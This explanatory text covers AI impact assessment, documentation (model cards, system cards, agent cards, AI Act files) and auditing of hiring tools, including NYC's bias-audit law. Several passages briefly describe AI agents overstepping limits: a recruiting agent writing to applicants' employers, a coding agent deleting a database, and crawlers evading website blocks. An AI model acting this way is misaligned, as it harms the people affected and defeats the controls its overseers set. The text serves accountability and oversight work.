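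A false match by a face recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest, lost time and a damaged reputation. But a system can also harm people while working exactly as specified. Accurate face recognition can still discourage people from going to a demonstration, and a test of its error rate wouldn't detect that. Similarly, if a manager tells a recruiting agent to verify every applicant's work history, writing to an applicant's current employer may be an efficient way to follow the instruction, but it would reveal that the applicant is looking for another job.

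The evidence on completed assessments isn't very encouraging either. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, found that existing reports often concentrate on single aspects such as privacy and don't address how people actually use the system. In parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on Canada's directive said that the people implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but that nobody had developed one. A department could therefore answer every question in the assessment and still not know whether its testing for bias, for example, was good enough.

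These are findings about the quality of assessments. They don't establish whether assessments prevent harm, and Data & Society calls that uncertain.

### Assessing one action at a time

An assessor can make the problem more manageable by looking at each kind of action separately. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and from the action that follows, and want organisations to control the tools and actions available to an agent as well as its access to data. They also use the expected harm of an autonomous action as a measure. A simple calculation of this sort multiplies four numbers:

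Expected monthly loss = number of actions × error rate × loss per error × share of errors not corrected in time

The employer's 2,000 applications a year are too few for a useful example, so suppose a large staffing agency runs the same recruiting agent for many clients. All figures are illustrative.

| Action | Number per month | Error rate | Loss per error | Not corrected in time | Expected monthly loss |
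|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a rejection | 8,000 | 1% | €200 | 50% | €8,000 |
| Booking an interview | 2,000 | 2% | €20 | 10% | €80 |
| Deleting a file | 500 | 0.2% | €5,000 | 100% | €5,000 |

The agent sends 16 rejections for every file it deletes, and it gets rejections wrong five times as often. Mistaken deletions still cause more than half as much total harm as mistaken rejections, because each one is serious and nobody can undo it. Interview bookings have the highest error rate but cause little harm, since a phone call usually fixes the mistake.

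Dividing each loss by the number of actions gives an average loss of 4 cents per booking, €1 per rejection and €10 per deletion. If the agency could have somebody check 500 actions a month, checking the deletions could save up to €5,000, while checking 500 randomly chosen rejections could save only about €500. An overall error rate for the agent would not show this difference.

In the formula, reversibility affects the share of errors not corrected in time. If the agency keeps deleted files for 30 days and staff notice 95% of the mistakes within that period, the expected loss from deletions falls from €5,000 to €250, although the agent is no more accurate.

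When an AI agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the agency using it can withdraw the rejection until it fills the post, but only if someone notices the mistake. The applicant usually can't tell, because she doesn't know how the agent read her CV. By the time anyone checks, she may also have taken a worse job. An assessor should therefore count an action as reversible only if someone is likely to discover the error while there is still time to undo it.

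### Numbers the assessor doesn't have

The calculation is less precise than it looks, particularly for rare actions. If the true error rate were 0.2%, a test of 500 deletions would show no errors about 37% of the time (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An assessor who then recorded an error rate of zero would wrongly conclude that deletions were harmless, because that test result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate the expected loss would be €15,000 a month, almost twice the loss from rejections.

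An average loss can also hide a rare but disastrous one. Wrong deletions would average €5,000 if each cost that much, or if one in a thousand destroyed a database worth €5 million and the others cost nothing. The table would be the same in both cases, but the agency might survive only the first, so the assessor should record the worst plausible loss alongside the average.

It matters, too, who loses the money. If the files belong to the agency, it bears the €5,000 itself, while the €8,000 from mistaken rejections falls on applicants. A total of €13,080 treats these as the same kind of cost. The agency has a good commercial reason to fix the deletions and a weaker one to fix the rejections, which is one reason to let applicants or their representatives comment on the assessment. (The same €8,000 could also consist of mistakes scattered at random or of mistakes made almost entirely about people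 with foreign qualifications.)

The total expected loss leaves out any action the assessor didn't think of, such as sending a letter to an applicant's current employer. It also leaves out harm from actions that count as correct. For example, a client might tell the agent to reject anyone with a gap of more than a year in their CV. Rejecting a parent who had spent two years caring for a child would then not count as an error.

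Small effects can add up even when none of them is an error. If the agent asks each of the 8,000 rejected applicants for one more document and each spends five minutes finding it, together they lose about 670 hours a month.

The rows also depend on one another. If the agent deletes an applicant's file, for example, the agency may be unable to correct her mistaken rejection. Other agents can also change the numbers. Applicants' own agents might respond to each rejection by applying to three more of the agency's clients. The number of rejections would then depend partly on how many the agency had already sent, so last month's figure would be a poor forecast of next month's.

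### Repairs

The most useful fix is probably to limit the agent to actions that someone can assess. If the recruiting agent can write only to addresses that applicants have given in their applications, the assessor no longer has to estimate how often it will write to their employers. Cutting the kinds of action from five to three reduces the possible ten-step sequences from about 9.8 million to 59,049. That is still far too many to examine one by one, and the messages can still say almost anything, but the table would at least have a row for every kind of action.

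The recruiting agent would be almost as useful if it couldn't write to strangers, but a coding agent might not be worth having without a terminal. For the coding agent, it makes more sense to restrict which systems it can reach. Any restriction helps only if the agent can't get around it, which depends on how the organisation enforces it.

Assessors could also grade each action by its autonomy and reversibility, and require more evidence for higher grades. Canada already grades whole systems partly by reversibility, and Chan and colleagues' criterion of directness of impact would cover much of autonomy. An action that the agent takes alone and nobody can undo would need thorough testing and an outside reviewer. Actions that staff approve beforehand or can easily reverse would need less. Grading each action, rather than the whole agent, prevents many harmless features from offsetting a dangerous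 one in the overall grade.

Grading each action separately misses the harm that actions can do in combination. Looking someone up online and sending an email are each fairly harmless, but the agent that found a court report about the wrong woman did damage by doing one after the other. An assessor can catch some of these harms by working through a few complete runs, including some in which a tool returns false information. She can't cover every combination, so the agent as a whole still needs a grade at least as high as that of its most dangerous action.

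Any of these assessments goes out of date when the agent changes. Canada's scope guide calls for a new assessment after a significant modification, such as an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities or a change in the people it affects, but not after routine maintenance or retraining with no significant effect. For an agent, new tools and permissions should count as significant even if the language model is the same. But the deployer doesn't always have to start again. A new tool adds rows to the table and may alter the rows it interacts with, whereas a new language model can change every error rate and leave the list of actions as it was. The provider needs to tell the deployer about both kinds of change before they take effect, and a contract can require that.

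The 2024 Canadian draft would also require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. This duty suits agents well, because a complaint might reveal that the agent had written to an applicant's current employer, and the assessor could then add such letters to the list of actions. That would be too late for the first applicant, so a department would be wise to start with a small number of applications and compare what the agent does with the forecast before giving it the rest.

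## Documenting the system

A forecast of a system's harms is useful later only if people can find out which system it described. A description of the CV-scoring model fits on a few pages and stays accurate until somebody changes the model. The recruiting agent needs a longer description, and parts of it can become inaccurate without anyone deciding to change anything.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

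Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The people who compile the data record why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it suits. Datasheets are mainly for developers deciding whether to train a model on the data. A datasheet for the CV-scoring model's training data would let them check who decided which past applicants counted as good. If the labels just record whom recruiters invited, the model will learn to repeat the recruiters' preferences.

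A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model. It lists the uses the developers intended and those they advise against, and it reports how they tested the model and how well it did for different groups of people. A buyer can use it to check whether anyone has tested the model on people like the buyer's own applicants.

System cards cover a whole product, including the filters, tools and safeguards around the model. AI companies publish them for customers, researchers and the public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and a terminal on a virtual computer. OpenAI tested it for false statements, fairness, cyber capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its rules), among other things. Such a card shows whether the company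 tested the product people use or only the model inside it.

Model cards are mostly voluntary, and developers often skip the parts a buyer most needs. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Cards that are filled in can also lack detail, and Staufer and colleagues reproduce the one for HubSpot's Breeze agents as an example. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the system but gives no methodology or results.

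### The AI Act's technical documentation

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk hiring systems such as the CV-scoring model and the recruiting agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write this documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must be clear enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies.

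The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation, which include most of what a good model card covers, such as accuracy for specific groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes. Providers must also describe their training data in datasheets where relevant, explain their main design choices and what they want the system to optimise for, include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe the changes they make over the system's lifetime.

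Small firms can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-caps. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the industry association ACT, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. A firm that sells recruiting software to thousands of employers could easily be that small.

The file is intended for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products. Under the article as originally adopted, shown on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance without a notified body. An authority can demand the file, and in some cases the source code, but until one does, perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file. The employer receives instructions for use, but nothing from the file goes to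 the applicant.

### An entry for each system

A short entry for the CV-scoring model might look like this. All details in both entries are invented.

| Item | CV-scoring model |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.1, January 2026 |
| Purpose | Rank applicants for supervisor posts; not for promotions or dismissals |
| Input and output | One CV; a whole number from 0 to 100 |
| Training data | 60,000 applications from 2019 to 2024, labelled by whether a recruiter invited the applicant |
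| Test results | Agrees with a panel of recruiters on 84% of men's CVs and 78% of women's |
| Known weakness | Scores CVs with career breaks too low |
| Use | A recruiter sorts by score and decides whom to invite |

With this entry, a reader could ask useful questions about the gap between men and women or the source of the labels. An auditor with access to version 4.1 could also repeat the test and should get the same result.

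The recruiting agent's entry needs a description of its language model too, but most of the rows concern other things:

| Item | Recruiting agent |
|---|---|
| Language model | Another company's general-purpose model, March 2026 version |
| Standing instructions | Provider's instructions, version 12; employer's additions, version 3 |
| Task | Written by the manager for each run |
| Tools | Web search, mailbox, calendar, applicant database |
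| Permissions | Can read the whole mailbox, write to any address and book interviews; cannot delete applicant records |
| Memory | Notes on applicants and earlier runs, kept for 12 months |
| Approval points | A recruiter approves job offers; nobody approves searches, questions or rejections |
| Stopping rules | Stops when it has filled the posts, on 31 March, or after three failed attempts at a step; the manager can stop it at any time |
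| Connected services | Job board, search engine, video calls, applicants' own scheduling agents |
| Test results | Wrote to someone other than the applicant in 10 of 500 simulated runs |

The extra rows are necessary because the same language model behaves differently when their contents change. If the employer restricts the mailbox to addresses in the applications, the agent can no longer write to an applicant's current employer, even though its language model is the same. If the IT department gives that language model a terminal and tells it to clear out old test data, it becomes the coding agent that deletes a logistics company's database. The same model card would be equally accurate for both agents but contain almost nothing about how they differ.

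The entry should also record how each limit works. Nannini and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "do not delete files" isn't a security control, because the model may not follow it. Giving the agent no function for deleting files is much more reliable. An entry that reads "cannot delete applicant records" could describe either limit, but only the lack of a delete function would reassure an applicant.

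Neither company can complete the table alone. The provider knows the model version and its own standing instructions, while the employer knows which accounts it connected and what its manager asked for. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem with HubSpot's platform for building agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use the platform, and customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

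Annex IV, as adopted in 2024, covers some of the rows. It asks for the versions of relevant software, human oversight measures, and how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. It has no separate heading for permissions, memory, standing instructions or stopping rules. A careful provider would describe these under the system's architecture or design, but a provider could omit them and still fill in every heading. The European Commission can amend the annex in light of technical progress, so fixing this wouldn't take a new law.

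### Reward reports

In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a different kind of document for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Such a system may change how the people around it behave, which then affects what it learns. A description of the data and the model at one moment leaves out this feedback.

In a reward report, the designers record what they are rewarding and why, what effects they expect, who has a say in the design, and how they will monitor the system. They also keep a log of later changes. If the provider had rewarded the recruiting agent for filling posts quickly, the designers might predict in the report that the agent would favour applicants who answer at once. A reader could compare that prediction with what happened to applicants who work night shifts.

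Reward reports only partly fit today's agents, because an agent's provider often buys a language model that another company trained, and may not know which behaviour that company rewarded. The manager also gives the agent its immediate goal as text, without further training. Writing down the expected effects in advance and revisiting them later is probably the most useful part to copy. Canada's impact assessments do some of this for whole systems, but a reward report ties each expectation to a design choice that someone could reverse.

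### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues have produced "agent cards" for 30 products. Each card has 45 fields in six categories, including the company behind the agent, its technical capabilities, its autonomy, how it interacts with other systems, and safety.

The paper's sample card, for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, shows how specific the fields can be. It records that the agent can act on files and through terminal commands, keeps its memory in text files, and by default asks before editing a file or running a command. It also records that users can turn on automatic approval, which gives the agent much more autonomy. A buyer could compare two products on these points, although no field covers standing instructions.

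The researchers chose the products from 95 candidates by applying three sets of criteria as of 31 December 2025. First, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, handle underspecified instructions and change its environment. In practice, this meant, among other things, that it could make at least three tool calls in a row without help and write to a computer. Second, it had to be important, which meant that it attracted strong public interest, its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Third, it had to be publicly available, easy to set up and useful for general tasks.

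The last condition excludes products that only do recruitment, so the employer's agent wouldn't qualify. But 13 of the 30 are platforms where companies build agents for their own business tasks, and HR is one of the advertised uses.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Four agents that can run autonomously had no documented way to be stopped, and 21 agents had no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

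Only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are among the 13 that the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists as having frontier levels of autonomy, so the other nine had none. The count of four may be too high, because in one case study Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with a dedicated system card, and their entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5.

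The Index relies on public documents and correspondence with companies, and the researchers did not test how any agent behaves. An empty field therefore means only that they found nothing, as the company may have run an evaluation and kept it private. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. A filled field also doesn't prove that an agent behaves as its company says. Perplexity, for example, publishes the names by which websites can recognise its crawlers, but Staufer and colleagues cite an investigation by the internet company Cloudflare that documented undeclared crawlers evading websites' blocks.

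Some of these products will also have changed since December 2025, so a buyer would have to check the entries again.

### How a description goes out of date

The recruiting agent's entry, like its impact assessment, goes out of date when the agent gets a new language model or tool, but at least somebody decides to make such a change.

Memory is harder to document because it changes in ordinary use. For example, the agent might note that several applicants from the same town declined interviews because of the commute, and then contact people from that town last in later runs. Its model, tools and instructions would still match the documentation, but it would treat applicants from that town worse than it did when the assessor tested it.

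Changes elsewhere can have the same effect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score to guide anaesthesia or set off alarms. When the first system's provider improves it with data from more patients, the other systems receive scores calculated differently from those they were tested with. They may then perform worse even though nobody has changed them. A recruiting agent that relies on a job board's ranking of applicants faces a similar risk.

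### Substantial modification

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the existing user is the only one. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company made the change, that company can become the provider.

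For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

Schnurr works through the rule with a CV-screening system at a retailer. (He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank that received input from members including Apple and Microsoft.) If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, this is likely to be a substantial modification. He finds it much less clear what happens if the retailer:

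- uses the system for all its vacancies and not just entry-level ones
- periodically retrains it on the most recent twelve months of applications
- changes the weights and the cut-off score through a menu the vendor provides
- receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying language model

Changing the weights involves no new code or data, but it can affect who gets an interview. The equivalent for the recruiting agent is editing its instructions, which anyone at the employer with access to the settings could do in a minute. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

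Schnurr points out that how often a system needs reassessment depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the original assessment. A provider that plans for many kinds of change has more work at the start but fewer reassessments later. It could abuse this by writing a plan vague enough to cover nearly any change, but the documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements after each planned change.

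### The argument about untraceable drift

Nannini and colleagues apply the rule to agents and distinguish three cases. Choosing among documented tools, or using information from earlier in the same session, does not count as a modification if the provider anticipated and tested it. Updating the model's weights from data gathered in use may count as one. The hardest case is behavioural drift, when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or builds up memories that gradually change what it does.

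EU product law mostly treats a modification as a discrete event, such as a software update, that separates one version of a system from the next. Agents that adapt continuously don't fit this model, and Nannini and colleagues call the mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

They therefore argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. A provider must show that its system remains accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and must monitor it after sale. A provider that can't detect when an agent has left the range of behaviour it assessed can't show that the agent now in use meets these requirements.

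Calling this the current legal position is an overstatement, because the high-risk duties for hiring systems haven't taken effect and a provider can still sell such an agent for now.

The reasoning is hard to fault, partly because much of it follows from the meaning of "untraceable". A provider that can't tell whether its agent has changed can't prove that it hasn't. The disagreement is over how many agents are untraceable in this sense.

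One reply is that most of what changes in an agent is easy to copy and compare, because its instructions, permissions, list of tools and stored notes are files. A provider can save a dated version of them every night. The provider of the recruiting agent could then find the note about the town and the day the agent wrote it. Nannini and colleagues recommend such snapshots, together with monitoring and thresholds that trigger a reassessment.

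A snapshot shows that a note exists, but the provider still has to find out how the note affects the agent's behaviour. With the CV-scoring model, the provider could rescore the same 500 CVs, and any different score would prove that something had changed. The agent's behaviour, however, varies from run to run even when nothing has changed. In the invented test above, it wrote to someone other than the applicant in 10 of 500 runs, or 2%. Suppose a repeat a month later gives 15, or 3%. If the true rate were still 2%, about one test in twelve would give 15 or more by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 3,800 runs in each test.

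This takes a lot of work for even one behaviour, and doing it for every behaviour someone might care about is infeasible. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured several kinds of drift in groups of agents, so drift can be traced in principle. But they also think that researchers haven't yet developed mature methods for evaluating agents, particularly when several work together.

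A provider could instead prevent much of the drift by keeping to one version of the language model, allowing only listed tools, and erasing the agent's notes after each vacancy. The agent would be somewhat less useful, though perhaps not by much for an employer that fills four posts at a time. Search results and applicants' replies would still vary, but the provider can test for that before sale, which it can't do for a year of accumulated notes.

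The exception for planned changes might also help. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an agent's memory. The provider would have to set out in advance what the agent may remember and how this may affect its actions. Someone can assess a change described as "the agent may note which interview times suit an applicant", but not one described as "the agent improves with experience".

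The argument doesn't depend on whether the law counts drift as a modification, because the requirements on accuracy, oversight and monitoring apply either way. Someone could object that drift isn't a modification, since nobody has modified anything. If that is right, the provider might not need a new conformity assessment every time the agent writes a note.

So the argument is strongest against agents that keep open-ended memories and find their own tools, and fairly weak against a recruiting agent with a fixed configuration and short memory. It also depends on there being an original assessment to compare the agent with. A provider that has consistently excluded hiring from the uses of its general office assistant may never have assessed the assistant for hiring. Schnurr worries that such an assistant, once it can plan and use tools inside a company's systems, may contribute to hiring decisions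 even though nobody deployed it for them. The employer would then have an earlier description to check the assistant against only if it had recorded the assistant's tools, permissions and instructions itself when it connected the accounts.

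## Auditing a predictive model

Once a provider has documented a system, someone else can audit it, which means checking whether it meets a stated criterion, such as a legal requirement or a claim in its model card, and reaching a finding. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that an audit must have a specific target, serve accountability, and be done by someone separate from the team that built the system. A developer who measures her own model's error rate during training is therefore not auditing it, even if an auditor later uses the same formula.

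The CV-scoring model is about as easy to audit as an AI system can be, because it is stable and the employer's records show who advanced. But even audits of systems like this often have little effect. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some of these audits led to accountability outcomes, such as a redesign, a recall or a change in policy.

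### Who does the audit

An organisation can audit its own systems. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for doing this before launch. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, which principles it should meet and whom it might harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is responsible for each part and talk to those people.
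3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents the developers should have produced, such as datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the expectations from the first stage and plan how to reduce the remaining risks.

Internal auditors can see the code and the training data, and they can act before the system harms anyone. But they depend on the company they are judging. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2020 procedure, lost their jobs in that dispute, although Google said that Gebru had resigned.

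The provider or the employer can instead hire an outside firm and give it access. Auditors usually call this a third-party audit if the firm is independent, but Birhane and colleagues classify any auditor under contract to the audited organisation as internal. They have a point, because the client typically chooses the firm, pays it and decides what it may see.

Other outsiders work without a contract and usually without access. They can, for example, send a hiring system pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or test a product they have bought. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial systems for classifying faces by gender on photographs of 1,270 people. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. According to Raji and colleagues, the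 US standards institute NIST had tested face recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Outside testers choose their own questions, but they often can't find out why a system fails, and companies may retaliate against them.

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on internal checks. To complete the conformity assessment, the provider of the CV-scoring model will check its own quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It will then sign a declaration of conformity. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body, and their providers can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards. The assessors don't have to be separate from the people who built the system, so the assessment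 may not count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition.

### From the criterion to the data

The auditor of the CV-scoring model has to choose the criterion before she sees any results, because otherwise she could pick one the model happens to meet. The criterion could be whether men and women advance equally often, whether the model is equally accurate for both, or whether applicants with high scores turn out to be good supervisors.

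American employers most often look at the impact ratio, because US regulators use a rule of thumb based on it. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate is a reason to investigate. The ratio alone can't establish whether there was discrimination, whichever side of 80% it falls on. It also doesn't measure how well the model identifies good candidates, since a model that scored CVs at random would have an impact ratio of about 1.

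She then needs only each applicant's sex and result to calculate the ratio, and the employer has both. She may also need the training data and the model to explain the ratio, but the software company has these and may refuse to share them.

Next she has to define the groups and the outcome. Some applicants don't state their sex or race, and she must decide whether to leave them out. The outcome could be an interview or a place among the CVs that the recruiter reads. If the recruiter notices that the model underrates women and invites more of them to compensate, the model's bias won't show in the interview figures. An audit of the model should therefore use the earlier outcome, while an audit of the whole hiring process should use both.

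Finally, she chooses between past applications and test CVs. Past applications show what happened to real people, but they have to come from a period when the employer used the version under audit. With test CVs, she can isolate a cause by changing one detail and checking whether the score moves. This method is much harder to use on a system that acts over many steps.

### Calculating the ratio

Suppose the auditor examines a year in which the recruiter read further down the list than usual, and 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women advanced. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

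Another thousand applicants of each sex would have given a slightly different ratio, so she also needs a margin of error. The usual method takes the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√(0.7/300 + 0.6/400) ≈ 0.062

Here 0.7 and 0.6 are the shares of women and men who did not advance. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.85. The interval includes 0.8, so we can't tell from this sample whether the true ratio is below the threshold.

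The data do show a gap between men's and women's chances of advancing. If their chances were the same, a difference this large would occur less than once in 100,000 samples. An employer that reported only "we cannot confirm a ratio below 0.8" would omit the more important result.

With the same rates but only 40 applicants of each sex, the interval would run from 0.41 to 1.38, which is compatible with a strong bias in either direction. To get the whole interval below 0.8, the employer would need about 3,500 applicants of each sex, and few employers hiring supervisors have that many. Combining data from several jobs or companies would enlarge the sample, but it can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 100 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women advance for one job, while 100 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women advance for another. The ratio for women in the first job is 0.5, but the combined figures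 are 200 of 1,000 for both sexes, a ratio of 1.0.

The auditor should report the ratio, the interval, the model version and the people she left out. Then someone has to look for the cause of the gap. According to its invented documentation, the CV-scoring model scores CVs with career breaks too low, so the auditor could remove the breaks and score the CVs again. If most of the gap disappears, the provider knows what to fix, and the auditor can repeat the audit on the corrected version.

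### When two criteria disagree

The best-known audit of a predictive model compared its predictions with what happened afterwards. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool by the company Northpointe that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The reporters had no access to the model, but they obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They then checked court records for new charges over the next two years.

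| ProPublica's figures | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 24% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because they implied roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, as the last row shows. Each side was right about the rows it relied on. A defendant who won't reoffend cares how often the tool wrongly flags people like him, while a judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend.

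Researchers soon showed that no improvement to the tool could fully satisfy both sides while the groups' reoffending rates differed, unless its predictions were perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the relation that connects the rows of the table:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In this formula, p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. Suppose v is 60% and m is 40% for both groups. With the reoffending rates above, the tool would still wrongly flag about 42% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. The verdict depends on which criterion the auditor chose, and statistics can't make that choice for her. (The records also show charges, not crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, p itself is biased.)

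An employer would find this kind of audit hard to copy because it can observe job performance only for the people it hired. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on performance, but this also makes it a weaker test.

### New York's mandatory audit

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring systems. Its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. The auditor, who must be independent, calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

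The city's rules specify the calculations but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some of the calculations are also questionable. For a tool that produces scores, the rules compare how many people in each group score above the median, regardless of the employer's cutoff. In the example, if 530 men and 470 women scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.89, even though the ratio among those who advance is 0.75. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data across jobs and even employers, which can hide differences in the way described above.

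For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in late 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

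These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same model and only one may need an audit, and each decides for itself whether it does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

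The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Not publishing a bad audit could be rational because, although the law sets no minimum ratio, a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. That might cost far more than the law's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, as the rules allow, and most of the missing figures concerned indigenous people.

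New York State's Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. *Null Compliance* had reported that its researchers knew of no complaints under the law, but the test calls suggest that the lack of complaints is poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

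DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In 2026 it also gained a new commissioner and, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. The year's new law on hiring tools, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), only orders a study of how the tools affect city employees and doesn't change the audit duty. More staff should help DCWP check the audits that employers publish, but won't solve the problem of null compliance unless the department also investigates employers that publish nothing.

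The legal risk of a bad result has changed too. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, or practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. That December, New York State wrote such claims expressly into state law. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal employment discrimination agency, argues that weaker disparate-impact law removes one of the few legal incentives to check hiring tools, according to Hendrix (2026). Weaker law might also make employers less afraid to publish what they find. But applicants in New York can still sue under state law, so employers there still have a reason to hide bad results.

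### Audit-washing

Some critics think bad audits are worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance that a company is complying with norms or laws. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of Google's services during the same period.

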